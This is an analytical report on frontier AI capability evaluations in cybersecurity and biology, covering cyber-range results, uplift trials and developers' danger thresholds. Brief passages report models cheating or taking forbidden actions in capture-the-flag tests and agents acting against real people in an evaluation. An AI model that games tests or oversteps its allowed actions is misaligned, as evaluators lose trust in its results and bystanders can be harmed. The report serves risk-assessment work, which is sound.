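As in biology, the size of the gain depends on the test. Scores on ExploitBench have reached the maximum, so it can only understate further progress. Scores on the internal set from the summer of 2026 can still rise, and that set is probably a better measure of skill because recent flaws are less likely to appear in a model's training data. On FrontierCyber, GPT-5.6 Sol unexpectedly did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so either the categories are small or the human difficulty labels don't match how hard the challenges are for models.

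Even the smaller ratios are large for two models released about two months apart, and Zero Energy went from never being solved to being solved on every attempt in that time. Neither model solved an elite challenge, though, so an inability to find the most difficult flaws in real systems may still prevent some attacks. Anthropic's models have also kept improving at this kind of work. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 clearly beats Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench, ExploitGym, and tests named after OSS-Fuzz (a bug-hunting service for open-source software) and the Firefox 147 browser.

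### The arithmetic of chained steps

To complete the attack on The Last Ones, a model must succeed at all 32 steps. If it has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding at each step, it completes the attack with probability *p*³². The last column below gives the average number of steps it would complete if every run ended at the first failure.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 32 | Average steps completed |
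|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 9 |
| 95% | 19% | 15 |
| 98% | 52% | 23 |
| 99% | 72% | 27 |

When reliability per step rises from 90% to 95%, an increase of about an eighteenth, average progress less than doubles, but the chance of a complete attack grows more than fivefold. For small changes, the percentage increase in complete attacks is about 32 times the percentage increase in reliability, because the attack has 32 steps. A longer attack would have a steeper curve. Halving the error rate produces a smaller proportional gain when errors are already rare. Going from 10% to 5% multiplies completions by 5.6, while going from 2% to 1% multiplies them by only 1.4.

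The calculation assumes that steps are equally hard and independent, which we can roughly check against AISI's April results. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Under the assumption, it would complete each step about 95.3% of the time and the whole attack in 22% of runs. It completed no attacks in ten runs, which would happen by chance about 9% of the time. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, which implies 97.6% reliability per step and complete attacks in 46% of runs. It completed 3 in 10, and a result that low or lower would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. Ten runs are too few to reject the assumption, but both models finished less often than their average progress predicts. This would happen if a few late steps were much harder than the others.

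GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, which also suggests that particular steps block models, rather than errors occurring at a constant rate. AISI warns that such stalls are hard to interpret, because a model may lack the skill for the next step, or may have it but be unable to sustain a plan over such a long operation.

Two models that complete the same share of attacks today could have successors that differ greatly in hazard, depending on whether their failures are spread across the steps of an attack or concentrated in one. A model that completes 30% of 32-step attacks might be 96.3% reliable at each step, in which case a small general improvement would raise its completion rate steeply. Another model with the same score might never fail at 31 of the steps and get through the remaining one 30% of the time. Its completion rate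 would then rise only in proportion to its skill at that one step.

Models can also try again after a failure, which makes a complete attack more likely than the simple formula predicts. Suppose a single try at any step works half the time. With three tries per step, the model gets through a step 87.5% of the time and completes the attack 1.4% of the time. Five tries raise the chance of a complete attack to 36%, and seven raise it to 78%. The same model achieves these gains with a larger budget. Retrying only helps, however, when failures are partly a matter of chance and the model notices them. If the model doesn't know a technique it needs, more tries won't help.

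AISI's measurements fit the idea that larger compute budgets make models more reliable. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that each tenfold increase in a model's compute budget added about the same amount of progress on both older ranges, and observed no plateau. A 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so the expense is hardly an obstacle for a serious attacker.

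### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers argued over the same calculation several years before any model could complete a cyber range. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on sums with three-digit numbers until they reached about 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply. If dangerous abilities emerge the same way, a laboratory could train a hazardous model without any warning in the test results of smaller ones.

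Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring. An exact-match test gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. If a model must get five tokens right in a row, raising its accuracy per token from 60% to 90% raises its share of correct answers from 8% to 59%. When they instead measured how far each answer was from the correct one, GPT-3's progress at arithmetic looked smooth. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring methods that penalize near misses heavily. Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact matching could make gradual gains look like emergence.

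Later work partly supported each side. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang, 2024) tracked models by their *loss*, the error they make when predicting text. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, even with a score that gives partial credit, so harsh scoring does not explain every jump. Two other papers found that some abilities can be predicted in advance. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that several supposedly emergent abilities follow a smooth S-shaped curve, which researchers can predict from weaker models. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace, Klein and Levine, 2024) trained weaker models further on the task in question, and in some cases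 this showed in advance whether models with up to four times the computation would acquire the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues' mirage argument concerns whether a model's abilities change abruptly, but harm can jump even when abilities improve gradually. The harm from an attack often depends on whether the whole attack succeeds, just as an exact-match test gives no partial credit. An attacker who needs full control of a hospital's network and stops at step 31 of 32 has not done 97% of the damage. Counting completed steps doesn't remove the jump in harm, but it makes the jump easier to anticipate. This is a good reason to publish average steps as well as completed attacks, since the average can give warning while the completion rate is still zero, as it was for Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps.

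Some attacks cause harm before they are complete. Intruders may steal valuable files halfway through, so harm rises earlier and more gradually than the completion rate. For attackers who do not care which victim they hit, the chance of success still jumps, but at a lower level of capability than for someone who must break into one particular bank. At 80% reliability per step, a 32-step attack works less than once in a thousand tries, so a campaign against 100 similar networks has about an 8% chance of at least one success. At 90%, that chance is 97%, although each attack still fails 29 times out of 30.

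Harsh scoring is also unlikely to explain all of the leap on Zero Energy. Suppose the attack had 32 independent steps, and GPT-5.6 Sol's true success rate was 10%, with bad luck explaining its failures. It would then complete each step about 93% of the time. To reach even the cautious figure of 78% overall, GPT-6.2 Astra would have to complete each step more than 99% of the time, so the error rate per step would have fallen about ninefold. The number of steps is an assumption, since Zero Energy has no planned route, but Irregular's separate tests also found large gains between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

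### Defences, access and the rules of the test

The largest difference between the ranges and a real network is that no one is defending the ranges. In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, a model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy has automated security controls, but no team that watches and responds. Being able to retry without penalty greatly helps an error-prone attacker. A model that gets each step right half the time and can retry indefinitely will always finish a 32-step attack. If each failed try carries a 5% chance that a defender notices and shuts the model out, it finishes only 21% of the time. If that chance is 10%, it finishes only 5% of the time. When defenders can respond, reliability on the first try matters most, and an undefended range hardly measures it.

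However, many real organisations have nobody watching for attacks either. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems once inside. It is still unclear how much better protected a system the newer models can attack, and catastrophic harm probably depends on attacks against better-protected systems.

A mistake in Zero Energy's configuration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether models can break in from outside. AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting from inside separately in the next version. Zero Energy is also smaller than most corporate networks and has no cloud systems or real users, so there are fewer ways in but also less to search.

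The models had no internet access during the test, whereas a real attacker could look up published exploits. AISI has reason to restrict access. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents with internet access acted against real people in an earlier evaluation. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests, added tighter controls and live monitoring, and resumed most testing around the start of October. Safer test conditions may make newer models look weaker than they would be in the hands of a determined user.

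Cheating also distorts scores. All five models in one AISI study used shortcuts or forbidden actions in some of their capture-the-flag runs, from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A flag obtained by cheating is poor evidence of the skill the task was meant to measure. These runs still matter for judging hazard, because a criminal does not care whether a model reaches the target by the intended route.

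Defenders also use the same models. AISI tested its own systems with several of them and reports that each found weaknesses worth fixing. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month this autumn. Such repairs lower the remaining risk. They also make test results go out of date quickly, because an exploit that works in a benchmark may fail against software that has since been updated.

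Defenders' ability to keep up depends on organisation as much as skill. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that they cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep pace. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by September software makers were issuing patches at record rates and observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. However, a patch protects only the machines whose owners install it, and attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. A model that turns known flaws into working exploits within hours leaves those owners less time to install the patch.

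## Trials comparing people with and without a model

A model can attack a simulated network by itself, but making a biological weapon still requires people to plan the work and do it by hand. The hazard therefore depends partly on uplift, which is how much a model helps those people. Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have a model and the internet with a control group that has only the internet. Most published trials end with a written answer or plan, because hands-on work takes months and requires a laboratory and trained staff.

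### Written plans

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired participants to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. They worked in groups of 8 to 10 and had up to two days. The controls used basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded each plan on the key steps required.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
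|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 3.7 | – | 1.53 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

The figure for Sonnet 3.7 comes from an earlier round of the trial, under Deloitte's updated grading rules. Uplift rose by two thirds from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4, which came out three months later. Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, gave only slightly more uplift than Sonnet 3.7, though the trial used an early version that was probably weaker than the finished model.

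With groups this small, results can vary a lot by chance. If the margins in the table are 95% margins on each average, the true uplift could be from about 1.4 to 4.4 for Opus 4 and from just under 1 to 3 for Sonnet 4. If they instead describe the spread between individuals, the ranges narrow to about 1.8 to 3.6 for Opus 4 and 1.2 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4. In either case, the data are not enough to show that Sonnet 4 helped more than Sonnet 3.7.

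The ratio also cannot exceed 4, because controls scored 25% and a perfect plan would score 100%. It must therefore level off as plans get better, just as test scores do. The grading gave partial credit, and every participant made critical errors, with or without a model, so a score of 63% reflects the quality of a plan rather than its chance of working.

In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview by giving PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or biodefence 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders counted mistakes at 18 points where any mistake would guarantee failure. The table includes an earlier round with Opus 4.5.

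| Group | Size | Average fatal errors, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 people | 5.6 |
| With Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| With Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

People with Opus 4.6 made one more fatal error, on average, than people with Opus 4.5. The conditions differed slightly, since the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days and the later groups had three. The difference could also be due to chance. If individuals typically differ from their group's average by two errors, two groups of ten with equally good models would end up at least one error apart in more than a quarter of trials. People with Mythos Preview made 2.3 fewer errors than people with Opus 4.6. On the same assumption, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, so the improvement is probably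 real. People with Mythos Preview also did significantly better than a control group of six.

Even so, nobody produced a complete protocol, and all but two participants made at least four fatal errors. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two fatal errors, as did the best one written with Opus 4.6.

Average error counts may understate how quickly protocols are getting closer to working. An average of 4.3 errors means passing 76% of the 18 checks. If a protocol had an independent 76% chance of passing each check, about one in 140 would pass them all, compared with one in 3,700 for Opus 4.6. Under that assumption, cutting fatal errors by a third made a flawless protocol 27 times as likely. At an average of 1.8 errors, the level that Anthropic would have considered notable, about 15% of protocols would be flawless. These figures are only illustrations, because some checks are presumably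 harder than others and mistakes probably cluster. But, as with a 32-step cyberattack, complete successes could rise steeply after modest gains in average quality.

Working without a human participant, as an agent with extra tools, Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 fatal errors, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. If the people add little, a trial of written protocols largely tests the model, which could be done faster and more cheaply without them.

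Human judgment matters more when no published method exists. Anthropic gave ten similar biologists up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to devise a plan for a catastrophic biological agent. Outside experts found no plan that was both likely to succeed and heavily dependent on the model's help, and considered the results consistent with those from earlier models. In several cases, the model elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. Specialists in the field could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios, so the biologists seem to have lacked the ability to tell good ideas from bad ones, and the model did not make up for this.

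In November 2026, Anthropic ran a similar exercise in which teams of experts used Mythos 5.2. The exercise bears on CB-2, the threshold for help with novel weapons, which Anthropic describes as replacing the rare expert talent that limits their development. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the model's system card, quotes the main results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Opus 5.5. In each of two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. However, no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

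If teams had 16 hours in both rounds, the implied time saving rose from about fourfold to more than sevenfold, while feasibility stayed near the bottom of its scale. The days saved are graders' estimates rather than a measured difference between groups. Mowshowitz calls the results a modest improvement but expects a step change at some point, when someone finds a way around the models' remaining weaknesses. He is not convinced that exercises like this one will reveal it in advance.

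### Novices answering questions

Many biology questions have fixed answers, so scoring them doesn't depend on the grader as scoring plans does. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of tests. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy. They answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one longer computing task, either with models or without. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Those with models could combine several from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

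Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without a model to just over 17% with one, a ratio of about 3.5. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of answering correctly. The interval around the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the experts' 22.2%. On a related test about human pathogens, their scores were 10.4% and 41.3%, and experts scored 31.0%. Experts stayed ahead in molecular biology, scoring 32.5% to the assisted novices' 25.3%. The models had their usual safeguards, but about 90% of users gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

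Models did not help on one set, a virus-design task, where controls scored 58.2% and novices with models scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper that describes the method, and they suspect this removed the main help a model could have given, which was finding and digesting the literature. If they are right, an attacker who already has the right document gains much less from a model than the average uplift suggests. This result is less reliable than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused.

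On most tests, the best models did better alone than novices did with them. In molecular biology, the models scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of the people using them. Most participants tried to check the answers they received, but even when they reported complete confidence, they were right only about 45% of the time. Uplift, and with it hazard, could therefore rise without any increase in model capability if people learn to use existing models better.

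### The laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this help carries over to physical work. The few earlier published laboratory studies were short or had at most ten participants. The research group Active Site recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates from the Boston area, who had no more than two weeks of relevant experience. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet.

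The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that model the construction of a virus from a known genetic sequence, without using any dangerous pathogen. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocol. They chose their materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items, and they could try again as often as they liked. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

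The main measure was success at three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
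| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |

Only four people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five without. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%, respectively. According to a co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. It also settled an argument about the baseline, which is low but not zero, since a few novices with no teacher and no model can complete the core tasks in eight weeks.

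So few participants succeeded that two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead in the main comparison. Active Site chose the trial's size expecting about 19% of controls and 40% of the model group to succeed. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

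### What the pooled estimate allows

After seeing the low success rates, Hong and colleagues decided to pool all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to an AI model multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The interval includes both a ratio of 1, which would mean that models made no difference, and a ratio of 2, which would mean that they doubled success, so the data rule out neither. It also includes a reduction in success of a quarter. The values in the interval are not all equally likely, and the analysis gives an 85.5% probability that models helped at all. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that models more than doubled success, which is close to the 14.5% chance that they made no difference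 or reduced it.

The interval is evidence against a threefold or fivefold effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes with some confidence that there was no large effect, and reports signs of a modest one.

Models of roughly the same generation multiplied the scores of written plans by 2.5 and the accuracy of novices' answers by about 3.5, while the best estimate for laboratory work is a factor of 1.4. The three ratios are not strictly comparable because the people, tasks and scoring differed, but they suggest that much of the gain in plans and answers does not carry over to laboratory work. If so, a hazard curve based on plans or test answers would rise too steeply.

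The advantage of having a model was clearer in partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for all but one step, a larger share of the model group completed it. The model group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models grew cells successfully, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference.

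Participants with models averaged 23 prompts per day, but 40% of them never uploaded a picture of their work. Heavier users did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

The conditions were easier than those of a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and they did not have to join the separate tasks into one project. But they worked only four hours a day, could not study the subject at home and had no colleagues. An attacker with a year might do much better than either group. The effect on uplift is harder to predict, since extra time could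 help people without models just as much.

### The reanalysis of failed attempts

DNA assembly was the only task on which people with models did worse than the controls, although much of it is done on a computer, where a model ought to help most. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes what went wrong, based on a review of the model group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks by researchers at SecureBio and the policy institute RAND.

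Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and pick a method for joining them. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. Only 12 succeeded, so this count made it look as though nearly four out of five had failed at the manual work. The notebooks showed which pieces they had used in their final attempt.

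| People in the model group | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right DNA pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Also had a suitable method | – | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success at the hands-on step | 21% | 41% |

Only 29 people had a design that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper limit, because those with the wrong design might have failed at the lab work anyway. The 29 may also have been more careful than the rest. With so few people, the uncertainty range from chance alone is about 26% to 59%.

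The models had often given incorrect advice on the design. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts better. An obstacle that stopped about half of the participants in 2025 may therefore stop fewer people now.

As a rough calculation, if all 60 people had received a workable design and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That would have been 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the controls, raising uplift from 0.85 to about 1.75. The gain stops there because the hands-on step would then limit how many people succeed. In general, removing an obstacle that half of people get past can at most double the number who succeed.

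If a new generation of models removed three such obstacles, each of which had stopped half of the people who reached it, the effects would multiply and the success rate would rise up to eightfold. The rise could also be sudden, as on a stepped hazard curve, although better designs alone would double the success rate rather than raise it sharply from near zero.

The reanalysis does not measure uplift, because the 41% describes only people with models and uplift also depends on how people without them fare. The records from 2025 also cannot show whether a novice would trust a correct design, carry it out properly, and know what to do when the first attempt failed, so only a new trial could measure either uplift or these abilities.

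That trial would have to be larger than the 2025 one or use more sensitive measures. If better designs doubled success at all three core tasks, from about 5% to 10%, a trial of the same size would detect the advantage over the controls only about one time in five. Measuring success at single tasks and intermediate steps would make an effect easier to detect. Giving a third group the 2025 models would also help separate the effect of better models from that of more practised users.

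According to METR, the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, within the range of what major biology tests cost to develop. Staffing is harder than funding, since a team of four worked on the trial for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The co-author who wrote for METR would like such trials to run about every six months, testing several models together because most of the cost is fixed. Measuring how results change as models become more capable requires at least two trials with comparable tasks and participants.

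In the meantime, developers would have to rely on automated tests. The co-author argues that this is tolerable for a model whose safeguards the developer can tighten if a later trial gives a worrying result, but not for one the developer cannot withdraw, such as a model with downloadable parameters.

### Hands-on skill as a barrier

Researchers disagree about how far tacit knowledge protects against biological attacks. If it is the main obstacle, better written advice would give attackers only limited help, and hazard could stay nearly flat as models improve. In 2025, most of the experts Anthropic surveyed considered tacit knowledge important, but some thought its role as a barrier might be overstated. The company was unsure how to weigh laboratory skill against theoretical knowledge, and used a probabilistic model to estimate real-world risk from trial results.

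The Active Site trial provides some support for the barrier. Hong and colleagues suggest that video may teach sterile technique and the visual signs of healthy cells better than text, which would explain why participants preferred YouTube. Even with a workable design, more than half of the people in the reanalysis failed to assemble the DNA. Real pathogens could be even harder. Anthropic notes that recovering the virus in its protocol trial is difficult even for experts.

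In the same trial, more than half of the controls grew cells without a mentor or a model. This also weakens the case, because growing cells depends on skills that people usually learn from a mentor and was therefore supposed to be hard for novices.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. SecureBio's scientists, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, estimate how long each takes to learn:

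| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques such as pipetting | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

Amateurs and school students routinely learn the basic skills, and American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Jia and colleagues accept that novices' lack of expert judgment is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills, so a lack of laboratory experience is weak protection. However, someone who can perform each technique may still be unable to finish a project. In the trial, fewer than one in five novices produced even a harmless virus, although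 they had only eight weeks, which is short compared with the times in the table.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, conclude that models can already guide motivated users to biological weapons. They base this partly on the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself enough chemistry to carry out complex syntheses and build an explosive. They also asked three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, and report that all three gave accurate guidance.

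The conversations show that the models could describe the work, but nobody in the study followed the instructions. In the Active Site trial, novices with newer models tried comparable work and were no more likely to complete it than people without models. The historical case is harder to dismiss because it concerns one person with a strong motive and plenty of time, and a trial of paid students is weak evidence about someone like that. It also concerns chemistry, which requires different manual skills.

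Much of this dispute is about which skills an attacker would need. A model cannot pass on muscle memory, but people can acquire routine manual skills in weeks. Judgment takes years to develop, but Jia and colleagues note that experts can often put theirs into words in principle, even if they rarely do. A model could learn to supply that judgment, so better models are most likely to lower the part of the barrier that takes people longest to overcome.

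In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, models were still poor at telling which technical details matter, and Mythos Preview elaborated on ideas that could not work. More fluent advice may add little in the laboratory if that weakness persists, but if it disappears, novices could recover from failures that would previously have ended their attempts. Trials could test for this directly by recording what participants do after a failed attempt and whether a model can identify the cause from a photograph of the failed work.

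## Developers' decisions that a danger threshold was reached

Developers have to judge which scores on tests and trials call for stronger protection. Since May 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each announced that a model had reached a danger threshold, had come close to one, or could not be shown to be below one. The dates of these announcements don't mark sudden jumps in hazard.

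### How a threshold policy works

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes thresholds based on a model's capabilities, the estimated level of risk, and the computing power used to train it. All three companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which specify a capability and the safeguards that a model with that capability needs.

In May 2025, Anthropic's main threshold for weapons was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model at that level required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which combined filters against dangerous biological requests with tighter security against theft of the model. Models below that threshold stayed under the lighter ASL-2. Anthropic had added a higher threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially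 help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

Nobody can ethically test whether a student with a chatbot can build a weapon, so Anthropic chooses substitute tasks, sets a threshold for each, and judges the results as a whole. For Claude Opus 4, one team ran the tests, a second team criticised its findings, and the chief executive and the officer who oversees Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made the decision.

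Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Under the rule in Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the stronger ASL-3 safeguards apply if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has not yet established that the model is sufficiently far below it. The date ASL-3 takes effect therefore marks when Anthropic could no longer show that a model was well below the threshold, which could be long before the model is dangerous.

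### The ASL-3 decision of May 2025

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 for Opus 4. Its analysis suggested that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable and that uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk. It used similar thresholds in its trial of written weapons plans, although it considers such plans a much weaker test than a real attempt. People with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet. This was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

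The control group averaged 25%, so uplift of 2.8 would have required an average score of 70%. The Opus 4 group scored 63%, and with such small groups, chance could easily account for the seven-point gap. The published margins of error imply a probability of roughly 30% to 35% that the true uplift was above 2.8. For Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 1.70 and stayed under ASL-2, the same calculation gives at most about 5%.

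The trial could not have reached the upper bar of 5, because its scoring capped uplift at 4. Anthropic also gave an alternative upper bar, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If this means the difference between the two groups' scores, the trial could not have reached it either. If it means a score of 80%, it corresponds to an uplift of 3.2. Either way, a wide range of dangerous models would have produced results between the two bars, including just above the lower one, so the result of 2.53 was less reassuring than its distance from 5 suggests.

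Other tests pointed in different directions.

| Test | Anthropic's bar | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written weapons plans | 2.8 or less acceptable, 5 or more significant | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | Under 0.50 rules ASL-3 out, over 0.80 rules it in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | Same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Questions on biological weapons | Beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
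| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Evading DNA screening | Workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |

Opus 4 passed the upper bar on one virology task but fell far short on the weapons questions. Sonnet 4 scored too high on both virology tasks for those results to rule out ASL-3, but Anthropic ruled it out based on the evidence as a whole.

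Experts also found differences between the two models. Biosecurity staff from Deloitte spent three days trying to get the models to help with weapons development. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, while Sonnet 4 was about as helpful as its predecessor. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

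Anthropic decided to use stronger protections before it had these results. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025 that its next top model would have them whether or not it turned out to need them. Anthropic wanted to be ready before the protections became necessary, and it expected to need practice in running them. The timing of ASL-3 therefore depended partly on the company's release schedule and its engineers' progress on filters.

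Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 was provisional. The company was still studying whether the model needed ASL-3 and said it might return to ASL-2 if the model did not. It also warned that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold.

### Sixteen months of doubt about known weapons

Nine months later, in its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic still reported "significant uncertainty" about how much risk Opus 4 and its successors posed. The company did not know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagreed about how important tacit knowledge was, and the company's tests used substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

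Anthropic had also stopped collecting some of the evidence that could have reduced the doubt. It had not repeated the trial of written plans on its newer top models, and its February summary for Claude Opus 4.6 lists the result for Opus 4 instead. The company uses automated tests to check whether a model's general capabilities match or exceed those of Opus 4, and applies ASL-3 safeguards if they do. It saves the expensive trials for weaker models, where the result could change which safeguards apply. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, but it leaves the least data on how hazard changes among the most capable models.

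Anthropic applied very different protections to models with similar scores. On the first virology task, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model under ASL-2, scored 0.76. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both under the stricter ASL-3, scored 0.83 and 0.89.

In the same month, Anthropic adopted a third version of its policy, which puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds. The company must still say whether a model has crossed each one, but it must also assess overall risk, in reports that it expects to publish every three to six months. "ASL" now refers only to packages of safeguards. The threshold for known weapons became CB-1, which covers chemical and biological weapons, and the threshold for novel ones became CB-2. In explaining the policy, Anthropic wrote that models may spend a long time in a "zone of ambiguity", according to *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*,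 an essay on the forum LessWrong.

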